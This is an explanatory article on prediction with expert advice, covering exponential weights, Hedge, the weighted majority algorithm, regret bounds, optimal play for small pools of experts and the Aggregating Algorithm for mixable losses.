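# Exponential weights for prediction with expert advice, and how discounted and windowed variants forget old data

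## What is prediction with expert advice?

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in machine learning and game theory. A learner makes a sequence of predictions, and before each one it can consult several sources of predictions, called experts. It does not know in advance which experts are good, and it assumes nothing about how the data arise. It aims to do almost as well over the whole sequence as the expert that turns out to be best. The standard method, exponential weights, gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially as its losses add up. Some variants discount old losses or drop them altogether, so that recent performance matters more.

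An expert can be a person, a statistical model, a fixed rule such as "always predict rain", or one setting of a program's parameters. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) had cases of this last kind in mind in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. A designer has several learning algorithms, or one algorithm with a parameter that nobody knows how to set, and runs all the versions side by side under a master algorithm that combines their predictions.

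### The protocol

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) uses rain forecasting as its running example. Every morning, each expert states a probability of rain for the day. The learner hears all of these forecasts and then states its own. In the evening, each forecast is scored against the weather. A forecast of p has a loss of p on a dry day and 1 − p on a wet one, so a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.7 if the day stays dry and 0.3 if it rains.

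With K experts, each round of the general problem runs as follows:

1. Every expert gives its prediction.
2. The learner makes its own prediction, using the advice and everything it saw in earlier rounds.
3. The outcome appears.
4. A loss function scores the learner and every expert against the outcome.

A loss is a number, usually between 0 and 1, and lower is better. The number of rounds, T, is the horizon. In step 4 the learner sees the losses of all K experts, including those whose advice it ignored, and the name for this is full information. (In the harder "bandit" problem the learner sees only the loss of the expert it chose.)

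The learner commits to its prediction before the outcome appears, so whatever produces the outcomes can react to everything the learner has done so far. This source of outcomes is called the adversary, and the guarantees have to hold even if it is trying to make the learner fail. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the adversary choose the experts' predictions too.

Many papers use a simpler version of the protocol that leaves out predictions and outcomes and keeps only the experts' losses. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) uses this version. The learner spreads a total weight of 1 over the K experts, the K experts' losses are revealed, and the learner's loss is their weighted average. For example, a learner with weights 0.75 and 0.25 on two experts whose losses are 0 and 1 has a loss of 0.25.

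### Regret

Write L for the learner's total loss after T rounds, and L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K for the experts' totals. The learner's regret is

R = L − min(L₁, L₂, …, L_K),

its own total loss minus that of the single best expert in hindsight. Nobody knows who that expert is until the last round is over.

Without assumptions about the data, minimizing the worst-case total loss L is a useless goal, because a learner that ignores the data can do as well as any other. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether it rains. Every forecasting method then has an expected loss of ½ a day, so for every method there is some sequence on which it loses at least T/2 over T days. A learner that always forecasts 0.5 loses exactly T/2 on every sequence, so no method has a better worst case. Subtracting the best expert's loss fixes this problem. When the data look random to everybody,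 the experts also do badly, and the learner can keep up with them with little extra loss. As Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out, the hard sequences have some structure that one expert exploits, and the learner has to find out quickly which expert that is.

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, arrives at regret another way, starting from a statistics problem. A learner guesses numbers drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and its loss is the squared error. If it knew the distribution, it would guess the mean every time, and its expected loss would be the variance. A fair score is therefore the learner's expected loss minus the variance, which is the expected loss of the best constant guess. Comparing the learner with the best constant guess still makes sense without a distribution, so Orabona drops that assumption and uses the same comparison to define regret.

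A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T. Its average loss per round then approaches the best expert's average, or falls below it. Most of the theory concerns how slowly regret can grow.

A learner can have low regret and still have high loss if all the experts predict badly. A single fixed expert is also not always the right comparator. When one expert is good in the first half and another in the second, the best single expert may have a mediocre record, and matching it achieves little. Orabona concedes that for arbitrary sequences the single comparator loses the justification it had in the statistical case, but he keeps it for most of the book because it is simpler and still useful. The weakness of a fixed comparator motivates the discounted and windowed methods.

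### When one expert is perfect

The problem is easy when every prediction and outcome is 0 or 1 and one of the K experts is never wrong, even though the learner doesn't know which one. The halving algorithm starts with a list of all K experts. In each round it predicts what the majority of the list predicts, and after the round it removes every expert that was wrong.

Rakhlin and Kleiner (2008) prove its guarantee in the lecture notes *Online Learning*. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the experts on the list made it too and are removed. After M mistakes, at most K/2^M experts remain. The perfect expert is never removed, so K/2^M is at least 1 and M is at most log₂ K. With a thousand experts, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however long the sequence is and however misleading the other 999 experts are. Littlestone and Warmuth trace this kind of scheme to Barzdin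 and Freivalds, who studied a version for infinite pools of functions in 1972.

The algorithm fails if no expert is perfect. It removes an expert that errs in the first round and is right for the next million, just as it removes one that is always wrong. If every expert errs at some point, the list eventually becomes empty and the learner has no advice to follow. The learner could start again with a full list, but it can make log₂ K + 1 mistakes in each pass through the list, while the best expert may make only one. The learner could then make many times as many mistakes as the best expert, and the multiple would grow with K.

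Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy, the weighted majority algorithm, predicts by weighted vote. When an expert errs, the algorithm multiplies that expert's weight by a fixed factor below 1 instead of eliminating the expert. If the best of the K experts makes m mistakes, the learner makes at most a constant times (log K + m) mistakes, so log K is now added to m instead of multiplying it.

### Why not follow the leader?

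A simpler rule than weighting, called follow the leader, is to copy the expert with the smallest total loss so far. It doesn't require a perfect expert, and it doesn't permanently rule out an expert for a single mistake.

Two experts are enough to make follow-the-leader fail. The losses below come from *Adaptive Hedge* (van Erven, Koolen and colleagues, 2011). *Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2004) gives the same example with the experts swapped. No expert leads in the first round, so the learner splits its weight equally.

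| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Leader before the round | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 0 | none | ¼ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |

Because of the half point in round 1, the expert with the lower total loss is always the one that loses the next round. After 100 rounds A has lost 49.5 and B has lost 50, while the learner has lost 99.25. The learner's regret is 49.75, or about T/2, and it keeps growing at that rate for as long as the pattern lasts.

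Follow the leader does very well on data where the lead rarely changes. De Rooij and colleagues show that its regret is at most the number of times one expert overtakes another for the lead. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one expert is better on average than the rest, overtaking almost surely stops after finitely many rounds, so regret stops growing. In their experiments, many algorithms more sophisticated than follow the leader did significantly worse.

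Following the leader can succeed even against an adversary if the leader cannot move far in one round. In Orabona's number-guessing game, the leader is the average of all the numbers so far, and a new number in round t shifts that average by an amount on the order of 1/t. Following it gives a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T on any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. With a short list of separate experts, the leader cannot move gradually, and a half-point difference in the totals is enough to switch the learner from one expert to another.

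A cleverer way of choosing the expert would not help either, as long as the adversary can foresee the choice. In each round, the adversary gives loss 1 to the expert the learner is about to follow and loss 0 to the other. After T rounds, the learner's loss is T. The two experts' losses also sum to T, so the better expert's loss is at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2.

The learner can avoid this problem by splitting its weight between the experts. In the table above, a learner that kept half its weight on each expert throughout would have lost 49.75 over 100 rounds, for a regret of 0.25. But equal weights don't work well in general. If A were always right and B always wrong, the learner would lose T/2 over T rounds. The learner therefore has to shift its weight gradually towards the better expert.

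### Averaging and picking at random

Once the learner has its weights, it can turn them into a prediction in two ways.

If predictions are numbers and the loss function is convex, the learner can predict the weighted average of the experts' predictions. A loss function is convex if its curve, plotted against the prediction, never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the weighted average prediction is then at most the weighted average of the experts' losses. For example, if two equally weighted experts forecast rain with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 and it rains, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. The average forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.25. Rakhlin and Kleiner's regret proof uses convexity at this step.

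A learner cannot always average its experts' predictions. In Kalai and Vempala's example, a traveller chooses a route through a network every day and afterwards learns the times on all the roads, but the average of two routes is not a route. A learner that must answer yes or no has the same problem. In such cases, the learner can draw one expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and do what that expert does. Its expected loss is then the weighted average of the experts' losses, so the protocol with only weights and a list of losses covers this case too.

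A learner's rain forecast of 0.7 can be read as a number or as a rule to say "rain" with probability 0.7 and "dry" otherwise. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that the absolute loss of the number equals the probability that the randomized answer is wrong.

When the learner chooses at random, the guarantee concerns expected loss, so an unlucky learner can do worse. The adversary may know the weights but must not know the draw, and the learner needs fresh randomness as it goes along. Kalai and Vempala describe a variant of their method that draws its random numbers once at the start and reuses them. They warn that an adversary who watches its choices can force large regret on it, as on any algorithm that uses very little randomness. With randomness, Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm can bring its long-run rate of mistakes arbitrarily close to the best expert's, whereas the limiting bound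 for their deterministic yes-or-no version is twice as high. The factor of two is hard to avoid without randomness because the adversary in the previous argument makes the learner lose T while the better expert loses at most T/2.

### Origins

The idea of regret is older than the problem of prediction with expert advice. Orabona traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed judging a decision by how far it falls short of the best one for the true state of the world. Savage disliked the word "regret" because he found it too emotional. The word seems to have come from John Milnor in the same year.

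James Hannan extended the idea to repeated play in 1957, with a randomised procedure whose average regret goes to zero. As Kalai and Vempala present it, the learner adds a random amount to each expert's running total and then follows the expert with the best altered total. The range of the random amounts grows like the square root of the number of rounds. On the alternating losses above, the true totals never differ by more than half a point, so the choice soon becomes close to a coin toss. Hannan's paper is cryptic, and few people knew its results until computer scientists rediscovered them in the 1990s. Kalai and Vempala's basic method is essentially Hannan's, but they did not know of his algorithm when they wrote an earlier version of their paper. They later wrote of his analysis that "we don't understand it", and supplied simpler proofs.

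In 1965, Thomas Cover studied predicting bits with two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998), in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, call this the first study of the smallest regret a predictor can guarantee. Cover found that this regret is close to 0.399√n over n bits when n is large. For 100 bits, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi calculate that some strategy makes at most 5 more expected mistakes than the better expert on every sequence, and that every strategy makes at least 3 more on some sequence.

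The modern form of the problem, with an arbitrary pool of experts, developed around 1990. Littlestone and Warmuth presented the weighted majority algorithm at a conference in 1989 and published the journal version in 1994. Vladimir Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) generalised both weighted majority and Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating probabilities on evidence, to a decision maker with a pool of strategies and a given loss.

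Exactly optimal play is still unknown for more than a few experts. In the limit of long games, explicit solutions exist for up to five. Calder and Drenska (2026) study this limit in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* and prove that with six or more experts, no single adversary strategy based only on the experts' current ranking is optimal in every position. The optimal adversary strategy in that case remains an open question.

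## How do exponential weights work?

### The weighted majority vote

The weighted majority algorithm starts by giving each of the K experts a weight of 1. In each round, it predicts 0 or 1, whichever has the larger total weight of experts predicting it. When it makes a mistake, it multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by a fixed number β, where 0 ≤ β < 1. With β = 0, this is the halving algorithm. With β above 0, an expert that starts badly can recover once the others have made more mistakes.

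Littlestone and Warmuth prove the mistake bound by tracking the total weight of all the experts. Suppose the best expert makes m mistakes and the learner makes N.

1. The total weight starts at K.
2. Whenever the learner errs, the wrong experts hold at least half of the total weight, because they won the vote. The algorithm multiplies their share by β and leaves the rest alone, so the new total is at most (1 + β)/2 times the old one. After N mistakes, the total is at most K((1 + β)/2)^N.
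3. The best expert's own weight is still at least β^m, and the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

So β^m ≤ K((1 + β)/2)^N. Taking logarithms and solving for N gives

N ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln K) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

The bound also holds if the algorithm reduces the weights of wrong experts in every round, including those where its own vote was right.

For β = ½ the bound is about 2.41 × (m + log₂ K). With ten experts, the best of which makes 20 mistakes, the learner makes at most 56. The milder penalty β = 0.9 gives a worse bound of about 86. But if the best expert makes 200 mistakes, the bound is 456 for β = 0.9 and 490 for β = ½. As β approaches 1, the multiplier of m falls towards 2, while the multiplier of ln K grows without limit. A learner with a mild penalty therefore takes longer to find the good experts but follows them more closely afterwards.

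The ln K term depends on how much of the initial weight the good experts hold. If k of the K experts each make at most m mistakes, the final total is at least kβ^m, and ln(K/k) replaces ln K. Adding copies of a good expert therefore doesn't worsen the bound. The initial weights can also be unequal. Littlestone and Warmuth consider an infinite list of experts in which expert i starts with weight 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights add up to 1, and ln(i(i + 1)) replaces ln K in the comparison with expert i. For the thousandth expert, this term is about 13.8, about twice the value of ln K for a pool of exactly a thousand. Because no computer can store infinitely many weights, their working version keeps a growing finite part of the list, which makes the bound slightly larger.

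When a learner has to answer yes or no without randomness, weights built from sums of binomial coefficients give a better worst-case mistake bound than exponential weights (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Helmbold and Warmuth, 1996, *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*). Exponential weights do much better once the learner can randomise or average.

### Drawing an expert at random

The deterministic vote does worst when the weight is almost evenly split between the two answers. If slightly more than half of it is on the wrong answer, the learner is certain to err. Littlestone and Warmuth's randomised version predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the weight on 1, so in the same round it errs with probability only about ½.

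The proof changes very little. Let F be the share of the weight on wrong experts in some round, which is also the probability that the learner errs. If the algorithm now updates the weights in every round, the total weight shrinks by a factor of exactly 1 − (1 − β)F. This factor is at most exp(−(1 − β)F), because 1 − x never exceeds e^(−x). Write E for the sum of F over all rounds, the learner's expected number of mistakes. At the end the total weight is at most K exp(−(1 − β)E) and at least β^m, so

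E ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln K) / (1 − β).

The multiplier of m now approaches 1 instead of 2 as β approaches 1. If the best of ten experts makes 200 mistakes and β = 0.9, the bound is 234 expected mistakes, compared with 456 mistakes for the deterministic vote.

### Hedge

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the method from mistakes to any bounded loss. Their example is a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He stakes a fixed sum on every race and divides it among the friends according to how well each has done. He wants to end the season nearly as well off as if he had given all the money to the luckiest friend.

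The Hedge algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by β^ℓ after a round in which that expert's loss is ℓ, a number between 0 and 1. A loss of 1 multiplies the weight by β, and a loss of ½ multiplies it by the square root of β. The learner divides its stake in proportion to the weights. The bound for the randomised vote also holds for Hedge, with the best expert's total loss in place of m. The proof also needs the inequality β^ℓ ≤ 1 − (1 − β)ℓ for every ℓ between 0 and 1, which holds because the curve β^ℓ is convex and so lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints.

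This argument holds however the losses are generated, so Freund and Schapire also apply it to repeated games. In rock, paper, scissors, suppose one expert always plays rock, another paper and another scissors, and a loss counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a win as 0. Whatever mixture of moves the opponent has played, at least one fixed move would have had an average loss of ½ or less against it. Hedge does almost as well as the best fixed move, so in the long run its expected average loss is at most about ½. The same reasoning works for any finite game of this kind, with the value of the game in place of ½, even if the learner doesn't know the rules and the opponent knows both the rules and the learner's algorithm. In the same paper, Freund and Schapire turn the update into AdaBoost, which combines many classifiers only slightly better than guessing into one accurate classifier.

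Freund and Schapire also show how to choose β when the best expert's loss is known in advance to be small. If its total loss is at most B, a suitable β keeps regret below √(2B ln K) + ln K. For ten experts and B = 50, this bound is 17.5, regardless of the number of rounds.

### The weights in an example

It is convenient to write β as e^(−η), where η is the learning rate. An expert whose losses so far add up to Lₖ then has weight exp(−ηLₖ). Dividing by the sum of all the weights gives the share of the stake that the learner puts on that expert:

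pₖ = exp(−ηLₖ) / (exp(−ηL₁) + … + exp(−ηL_K)).

If three experts have total losses of 1, 2 and 3 after four rounds and η is 0.5, their raw weights are e^(−0.5) = 0.607, e^(−1) = 0.368 and e^(−1.5) = 0.223. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.198, gives shares of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If the first expert has a loss of 1 in round five and the other two have none, the learner loses 0.51. The totals are then 2, 2 and 3, and the shares become 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23.

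Only differences between the totals matter. If all three experts had lost ten points more, the shares would be the same. At η = 0.5, each extra point of loss multiplies an expert's weight relative to the others by 0.61, whether it comes early or late in the game. The learning rate sets how sharply the learner favours the leader:

| Learning rate η | Share at total loss 1 | Share at total loss 2 | Share at total loss 3 |
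|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

When η = 0, the learner ignores the data, and as η grows, its behavior approaches that of follow the leader. On the alternating losses that made follow the leader fail, a learner with η = 0.5 puts about 0.56 of its weight on the expert that is about to incur the loss. Its regret after 100 rounds is about 6.4, compared with 49.75 for follow the leader.

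### Proof of the regret bound

The regret bound comes from the same comparison of the total weight with the best expert's weight, but uses a sharper estimate of how quickly the total falls. Let W be the sum of the weights exp(−ηLₖ), L the learner's total loss, and L* the best expert's total loss.

The total weight W starts at K and is never less than the best expert's weight, which ends at exp(−ηL*). So ln W falls by at most ηL* + ln K over the whole game.

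When the losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K arrive, the algorithm multiplies each weight by exp(−ηℓₖ). This multiplies the total weight by the average of these factors, weighted by the shares pₖ: p₁exp(−ηℓ₁) + … + p_K exp(−ηℓ_K).

**The average factor is small when the learner's loss is large.** If an expert is drawn at random with probabilities p₁, …, p_K, its loss is a random number between 0 and 1 whose mean is the learner's loss for the round, h. By Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of the average factor is at most −ηh + η²/8. As a function of η, this logarithm has value 0 and slope −h at η = 0. Its second derivative is always the variance of some random number between 0 and 1, which is at most ¼. The logarithm is therefore at most −ηh + ½ × ¼ × η² = −ηh + η²/8.

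**Adding up the rounds.** Over T rounds the logarithm of W changes by at most −ηL + η²T/8. It also changes by at least −ηL* − ln K, so

−ηL* − ln K ≤ −ηL + η²T/8.

Rearranging and dividing by η gives the regret bound:

L − L* ≤ ln K/η + ηT/8.

The two terms pull η in opposite directions. A small η makes the learner slow to leave the bad experts, and ln K/η is large. A large η makes it overreact in every round, and ηT/8 is large. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln K/T), and the bound is then

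regret ≤ √(T ln K/2).

For K = 10 experts and T = 1000 rounds, the best learning rate η is about 0.136, and regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 per round. Halving or doubling η raises this bound to about 42. With four times as many rounds and η reset for the new T, the bound on total regret doubles and the bound per round halves. Because the best η depends on T, the learning rate has to be chosen differently when T is not known in advance.

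The number of experts affects the bound much less than the number of rounds does. Over 1000 rounds, a thousand experts raise the bound from 34 to only 59, and a million raise it to 83. Rakhlin, in *Online Methods in Machine Learning*, notes that when the experts are copies of one algorithm with different parameter values, the learner can therefore space the values closely without raising the bound much, if the computer can run all the copies.

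Rakhlin's own proof uses the weight sum to build a smooth approximation to a maximum. The function (1/η) ln(e^(ηA₁) + … + e^(ηA_K)) exceeds the largest of the numbers A₁, …, A_K by at most ln K/η. If each A is minus an expert's total loss, the largest belongs to the best expert, and the first term of the bound comes from replacing it with the smooth approximation. Rakhlin uses a looser inequality in place of Hoeffding's lemma, so his constant is twice as large for losses on the same scale.

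### A matching lower bound

No algorithm can improve on the regret bound √((T/2) ln K) by a constant factor when both K and T are large. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show this in *How to Use Expert Advice*, using experts that predict by tossing coins.

Suppose each expert says "rain" or "dry" every day by tossing its own fair coin, and the weather is a coin toss too. Any learner then has an expected loss of T/2. Each expert's total loss also averages T/2, but chance spreads the experts out, with a standard deviation of √T/2. Somebody is lucky. When K is large, the luckiest of K experts typically finishes about √(2 ln K) standard deviations below the average, and

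√(2 ln K) × √T/2 = √(T ln K/2).

The learner's expected regret is therefore about √(T ln K/2), whatever algorithm it uses. Because this is an average over random sequences, at least one sequence must produce regret that large. In Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' version, the learner even sees every expert's full list of predictions before the first round, but this does not help because it still cannot know which list will match the weather.

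The argument relies on losses that are linear in the learner's prediction. With some curved losses, such as squared error on a bounded range, regret can stay bounded as T grows.

For a small pool, the lower bound from the coin-tossing argument is well below the exponential weights guarantee. The luckiest of ten coin-tossers is on average only 1.54 standard deviations ahead, while √(2 ln 10) is about 2.15. With ten experts and 1000 rounds, no method can guarantee regret below about 24, and exponential weights guarantee at most about 34.

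*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) shows that the worst-case regret of exponential weights is √(T ln K/2), so a better proof could not lower the bound of 34. The paper also proves a lower bound of two-thirds of that for a much broader family of algorithms, which includes versions whose learning rate varies over time.

An adversary can nearly reach the bound with only two experts. If T is 1000, the best η is 0.0745 and the bound is 18.6. For the first 900 rounds, the adversary makes the experts take turns losing. The learner leans slightly towards the expert about to lose, which adds an average of about η/8 per round to its regret, or 8.4 in total. For the last 100 rounds, the adversary lets one expert win every time, and the learner loses about another 9.5 while it shifts its weight to that expert. Its total regret is 17.9.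 The alternating phase accounts for nearly all of the bound's ηT/8 term, and the winning streak accounts for the ln K/η term.

### Exactly optimal play

An optimal learner would limit its regret to about 12.6 against the adversary in that two-expert game. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) work out optimal play for two and three experts in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*. They prove that it is not exponential weights with any learning rate, nor any mixture of such algorithms.

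Their analysis starts from the fact that an optimal adversary can always give all K experts the same expected loss in the next round, so the learner's expected loss is the same whichever expert it follows. Expected regret is then the expected gap between the experts' average total loss and the smallest total. While one expert leads alone, the expected gap stays the same, because the leader has the same expected loss as the others. The gap grows only when two or more experts share the lead, since whichever of them does better next becomes the new leader. The adversary therefore tries to make the top two experts tie as often as possible.

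With two experts, the adversary tosses a coin each round to decide which one loses. The learner's best response is to follow each expert with the probability that it would end with the lower total loss if the coin tosses continued to the final round. The resulting regret is √(T/(2π)) ≈ 0.399√T, which is Cover's result.

The learner's formula is simplest in a variant where the game ends after each round with probability δ. If one expert trails by d points, the optimal learner follows it with probability ½ξ^d, where ξ is approximately 1 − √(2δ). For δ = 1/1000, the learner still follows an expert that is ten points behind with probability 0.32.

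With three experts in this variant, an optimal adversary tosses a coin each round to decide whether the leader or the other two experts lose. For larger pools, Gravin and colleagues conjectured that a strategy called COMB is optimal for the adversary in the limit of long games. COMB ranks the experts by their record so far and tosses a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones do well in the next round. *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang, 2019) proves the conjecture for four experts. It uses Drenska and Kohn's result that in long games the problem turns into a partial differential equation whose solution gives both players' optimal strategies.

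With five experts, COMB is not always optimal. Chase (2019), in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy*, found the first numerical signs of this. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, solved the equation for the game that ends at a random time. The optimal adversary groups the first- and third-ranked experts against the other three. COMB does equally well only when the top two experts are tied and the third and fourth are tied. The conjecture is about games that start with all experts tied, which meets this condition, so the solution does not by itself refute it. Calder and Drenska have announced a proof, to appear in a separate paper, that COMB is also not optimal for games with five or more experts that start this way.

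Calder and Drenska (2026), in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*, solve the game of known length. The same adversary strategy is optimal, and the regret is 45π^(3/2)/(256√2) × √T, or about 0.69√T. The long-game formulas give the following values for 1000 rounds:

| Experts | Regret under optimal play | Guarantee of exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.6 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 23.4 |
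| 4 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 21.9 | 28.4 |

The regret guarantee for exponential weights is thus about 48% larger than necessary with two experts and 30% larger with five. This excess goes to zero as the number of experts grows, because the coin-tossing bound approaches the guarantee.

In October 2026, Calder and Drenska proved by elimination that no adversary strategy based only on the ranking is always optimal with six or more experts. An expert too far behind to catch up no longer affects the game, so a ranking strategy that is optimal for six experts must treat the top five as the optimal five-expert strategy does, grouping the first and third against the second, fourth and fifth. By studying positions where one expert is far ahead, they also show that an optimal ranking strategy can group at most one other expert with the leader. The sixth expert must therefore join the larger group, which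 leaves one candidate strategy. That candidate fails in positions where three experts share a large lead. Choosing at random among ranking strategies or switching between them according to the time left does not help, so an optimal adversary must also consider how far apart the experts are.

A computer can in principle find optimal play for any number of experts by working backwards from the last round. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give such an algorithm for yes-or-no outcomes. It assumes the remaining outcomes are coin tosses and computes the expected final loss of whichever expert ends up best, once supposing that today is wet and once that it is dry. The difference between the two results determines today's forecast. They call the method impractical in general. Gravin and colleagues propose a calculation for finding an optimal adversary that takes on the order of T^K steps for K experts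 and T rounds. With ten experts and 1000 rounds, that is 10³⁰ steps, whereas exponential weights need ten multiplications a round.

Optimal play resembles exponential weights in one respect. Calder and Drenska show that when one expert is far ahead in the game with a random end, the optimal learner follows each of the others with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the size of the lead. This holds for any number of experts, even numbers for which nobody has found the full solution.

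## For which losses does the regret stop growing?

If the loss is linear in the prediction, regret has to grow like √T. With many curved losses, regret stays below a fixed bound however long the game lasts. Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm achieves this with the same weights as before, but it merges the experts' predictions differently.

### Why curvature helps

Experts that predict at random again show how the losses differ. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each outcome is 0 or 1, and each of K experts predicts ½ + h or ½ − h at random. The learner can do no better than predict ½.

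Under the absolute loss, an expert has an average loss of ½ per round whatever h is. The adversary can therefore make the experts' predictions as bold as possible by setting h to ½, and the earlier lower bound of about √(T ln K/2) applies.

Under squared error, the learner loses ¼ a round and each expert loses ¼ + h² on average. Over T rounds, the luckiest expert gains about h√(2T ln K) by chance, but the extra h² a round adds Th² to its loss. Its lead over the learner is therefore about h√(2T ln K) − Th², which is largest when h = √(ln K/(2T)). The maximum is ½ ln K, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994), in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice*, use experts of this kind to prove lower bounds for a wide class of losses. The Aggregating Algorithm's regret bound for squared error is exactly ½ ln K.

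### The Aggregating Algorithm

Expert k's share of the weight, pₖ, is still proportional to exp(−ηLₖ). Write xₖ for the expert's prediction and ℓ(x, y) for the loss of prediction x when the outcome is y. Each round then has three steps:

1. For every possible outcome y, the learner computes g(y) = −(1/η) ln(p₁e^(−ηℓ(x₁,y)) + … + p_K e^(−ηℓ(x_K,y))).
2. It finds a prediction x whose loss is at most g(y) for every y.
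3. When the outcome appears, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), as usual.

The number g(y) is a kind of average of the experts' losses that never exceeds their ordinary weighted average. Vovk (1999), in *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies*, calls g a pseudoprediction because it gives a loss for each outcome, but there may be no allowed prediction with those losses. A substitution function is a rule that turns g into a prediction the learner is allowed to make.

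Suppose two experts forecast rain with probabilities 0 and 0.7 and hold 2/7 and 5/7 of the weight. The loss is squared error and η is 2. If it rains, their losses are 1 and 0.09, so g(rain) = −½ ln(2/7 × e^(−2) + 5/7 × e^(−0.18)) = 0.227. If it stays dry, their losses are 0 and 0.49, and g(dry) = 0.295. The learner needs a forecast x with (1 − x)² ≤ 0.227 and x² ≤ 0.295, so any x between about 0.524 and 0.543 works.

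The weighted average of the two forecasts is 0.5, which is too low. Haussler and colleagues use this example to show that no formula based only on the average can work. If the experts instead forecast 0.3 and 1 with weights 5/7 and 2/7, the average is again 0.5, but the combined forecast must lie between about 0.457 and 0.476.

### Mixability and the constant bound

A loss is η-mixable if step 2 never fails. For any predictions by the experts and any weights, there must be a prediction x such that, for every outcome y,

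ℓ(x, y) ≤ −(1/η) ln(p₁e^(−ηℓ(x₁,y)) + … + p_K e^(−ηℓ(x_K,y))).

The condition is easier to read without the logarithm:

e^(−ηℓ(x,y)) ≥ p₁e^(−ηℓ(x₁,y)) + … + p_K e^(−ηℓ(x_K,y)).

The right-hand side is the fraction of their total weight that the experts keep after outcome y. The left-hand side is the fraction of its weight that the learner would keep if it were an expert. So the learner must be able to find a prediction that would keep at least as large a fraction as the experts do, for every outcome y.

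A loss that meets the condition for one η also meets it for every smaller η. *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (2018) defines the mixability constant as the upper limit of the η values that meet the condition. The loss is mixable if this constant is above zero.

The regret bound follows in a few lines. Give every expert a starting weight of 1, so that the total is K. In a round where the learner loses h, the condition ensures that the total weight shrinks to at most e^(−ηh) times what it was. If the learner's losses so far add up to L, the total weight is therefore at most Ke^(−ηL). It is also at least e^(−ηLₖ), the weight of expert k alone. So e^(−ηLₖ) ≤ Ke^(−ηL), and taking logarithms gives

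L ≤ Lₖ + ln K/η.

The proof of the √T bound used the same argument, but Hoeffding's lemma added η²/8 in every round. For these losses there is no such term, so the learner can set η to the largest value the loss allows. It does not need to know the horizon, and the bound holds after every round.

With η at the mixability constant, no learner can guarantee regret below ln K/η. Vovk proved this for large pools, and Chris Watkins extended it to any pool of two or more experts. *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2009) gives Watkins's argument. Suppose a learner could guarantee regret of at most a with K experts. It could then split K² experts into K groups of K, merge the predictions in each group, and merge the K results the same way, with regret of at most 2a. Repeating this would give regret of at most ma with K^m experts. If a were less than ln K/η, then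 ma would be less than ln(K^m)/η, which contradicts the result for large pools. The theorem also implies that no learner can guarantee a constant bound on regret for a loss that is not mixable.

### Log loss and Bayes' rule

A forecaster who gave probability q to the outcome that occurred has a log loss of −ln q. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Log loss has no upper limit, so the √T bound, which assumes losses between 0 and 1, does not apply.

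Log loss is mixable with η = 1. With this η, e^(−loss) is the probability an expert gave to the actual outcome, so the expert's weight is the product of these probabilities over all past rounds, which statisticians call the likelihood. Dividing each weight by the total gives the posterior probabilities of Bayes' rule, with equal prior probabilities for all K experts. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) credits Vovk with observing that the Aggregating Algorithm reduces to a Bayesian mixture in this case.

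The weighted average of the forecasts is the only prediction that meets the mixability condition, and it does so with equality. If two equally weighted experts give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the learner predicts 0.6. If it rains, the experts' weights become 2/3 and 1/3.

The bound has a simple proof here. The product of the learner's probabilities equals the average of the K experts' products, which is at least 1/K times the best expert's product. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln K. This guarantee holds even without the usual Bayesian assumption that one of the hypotheses generated the data.

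### Squared error

Squared error is mixable with η up to 2 when forecasts are between 0 and 1 and the outcome is yes or no, so regret never exceeds ½ ln K.

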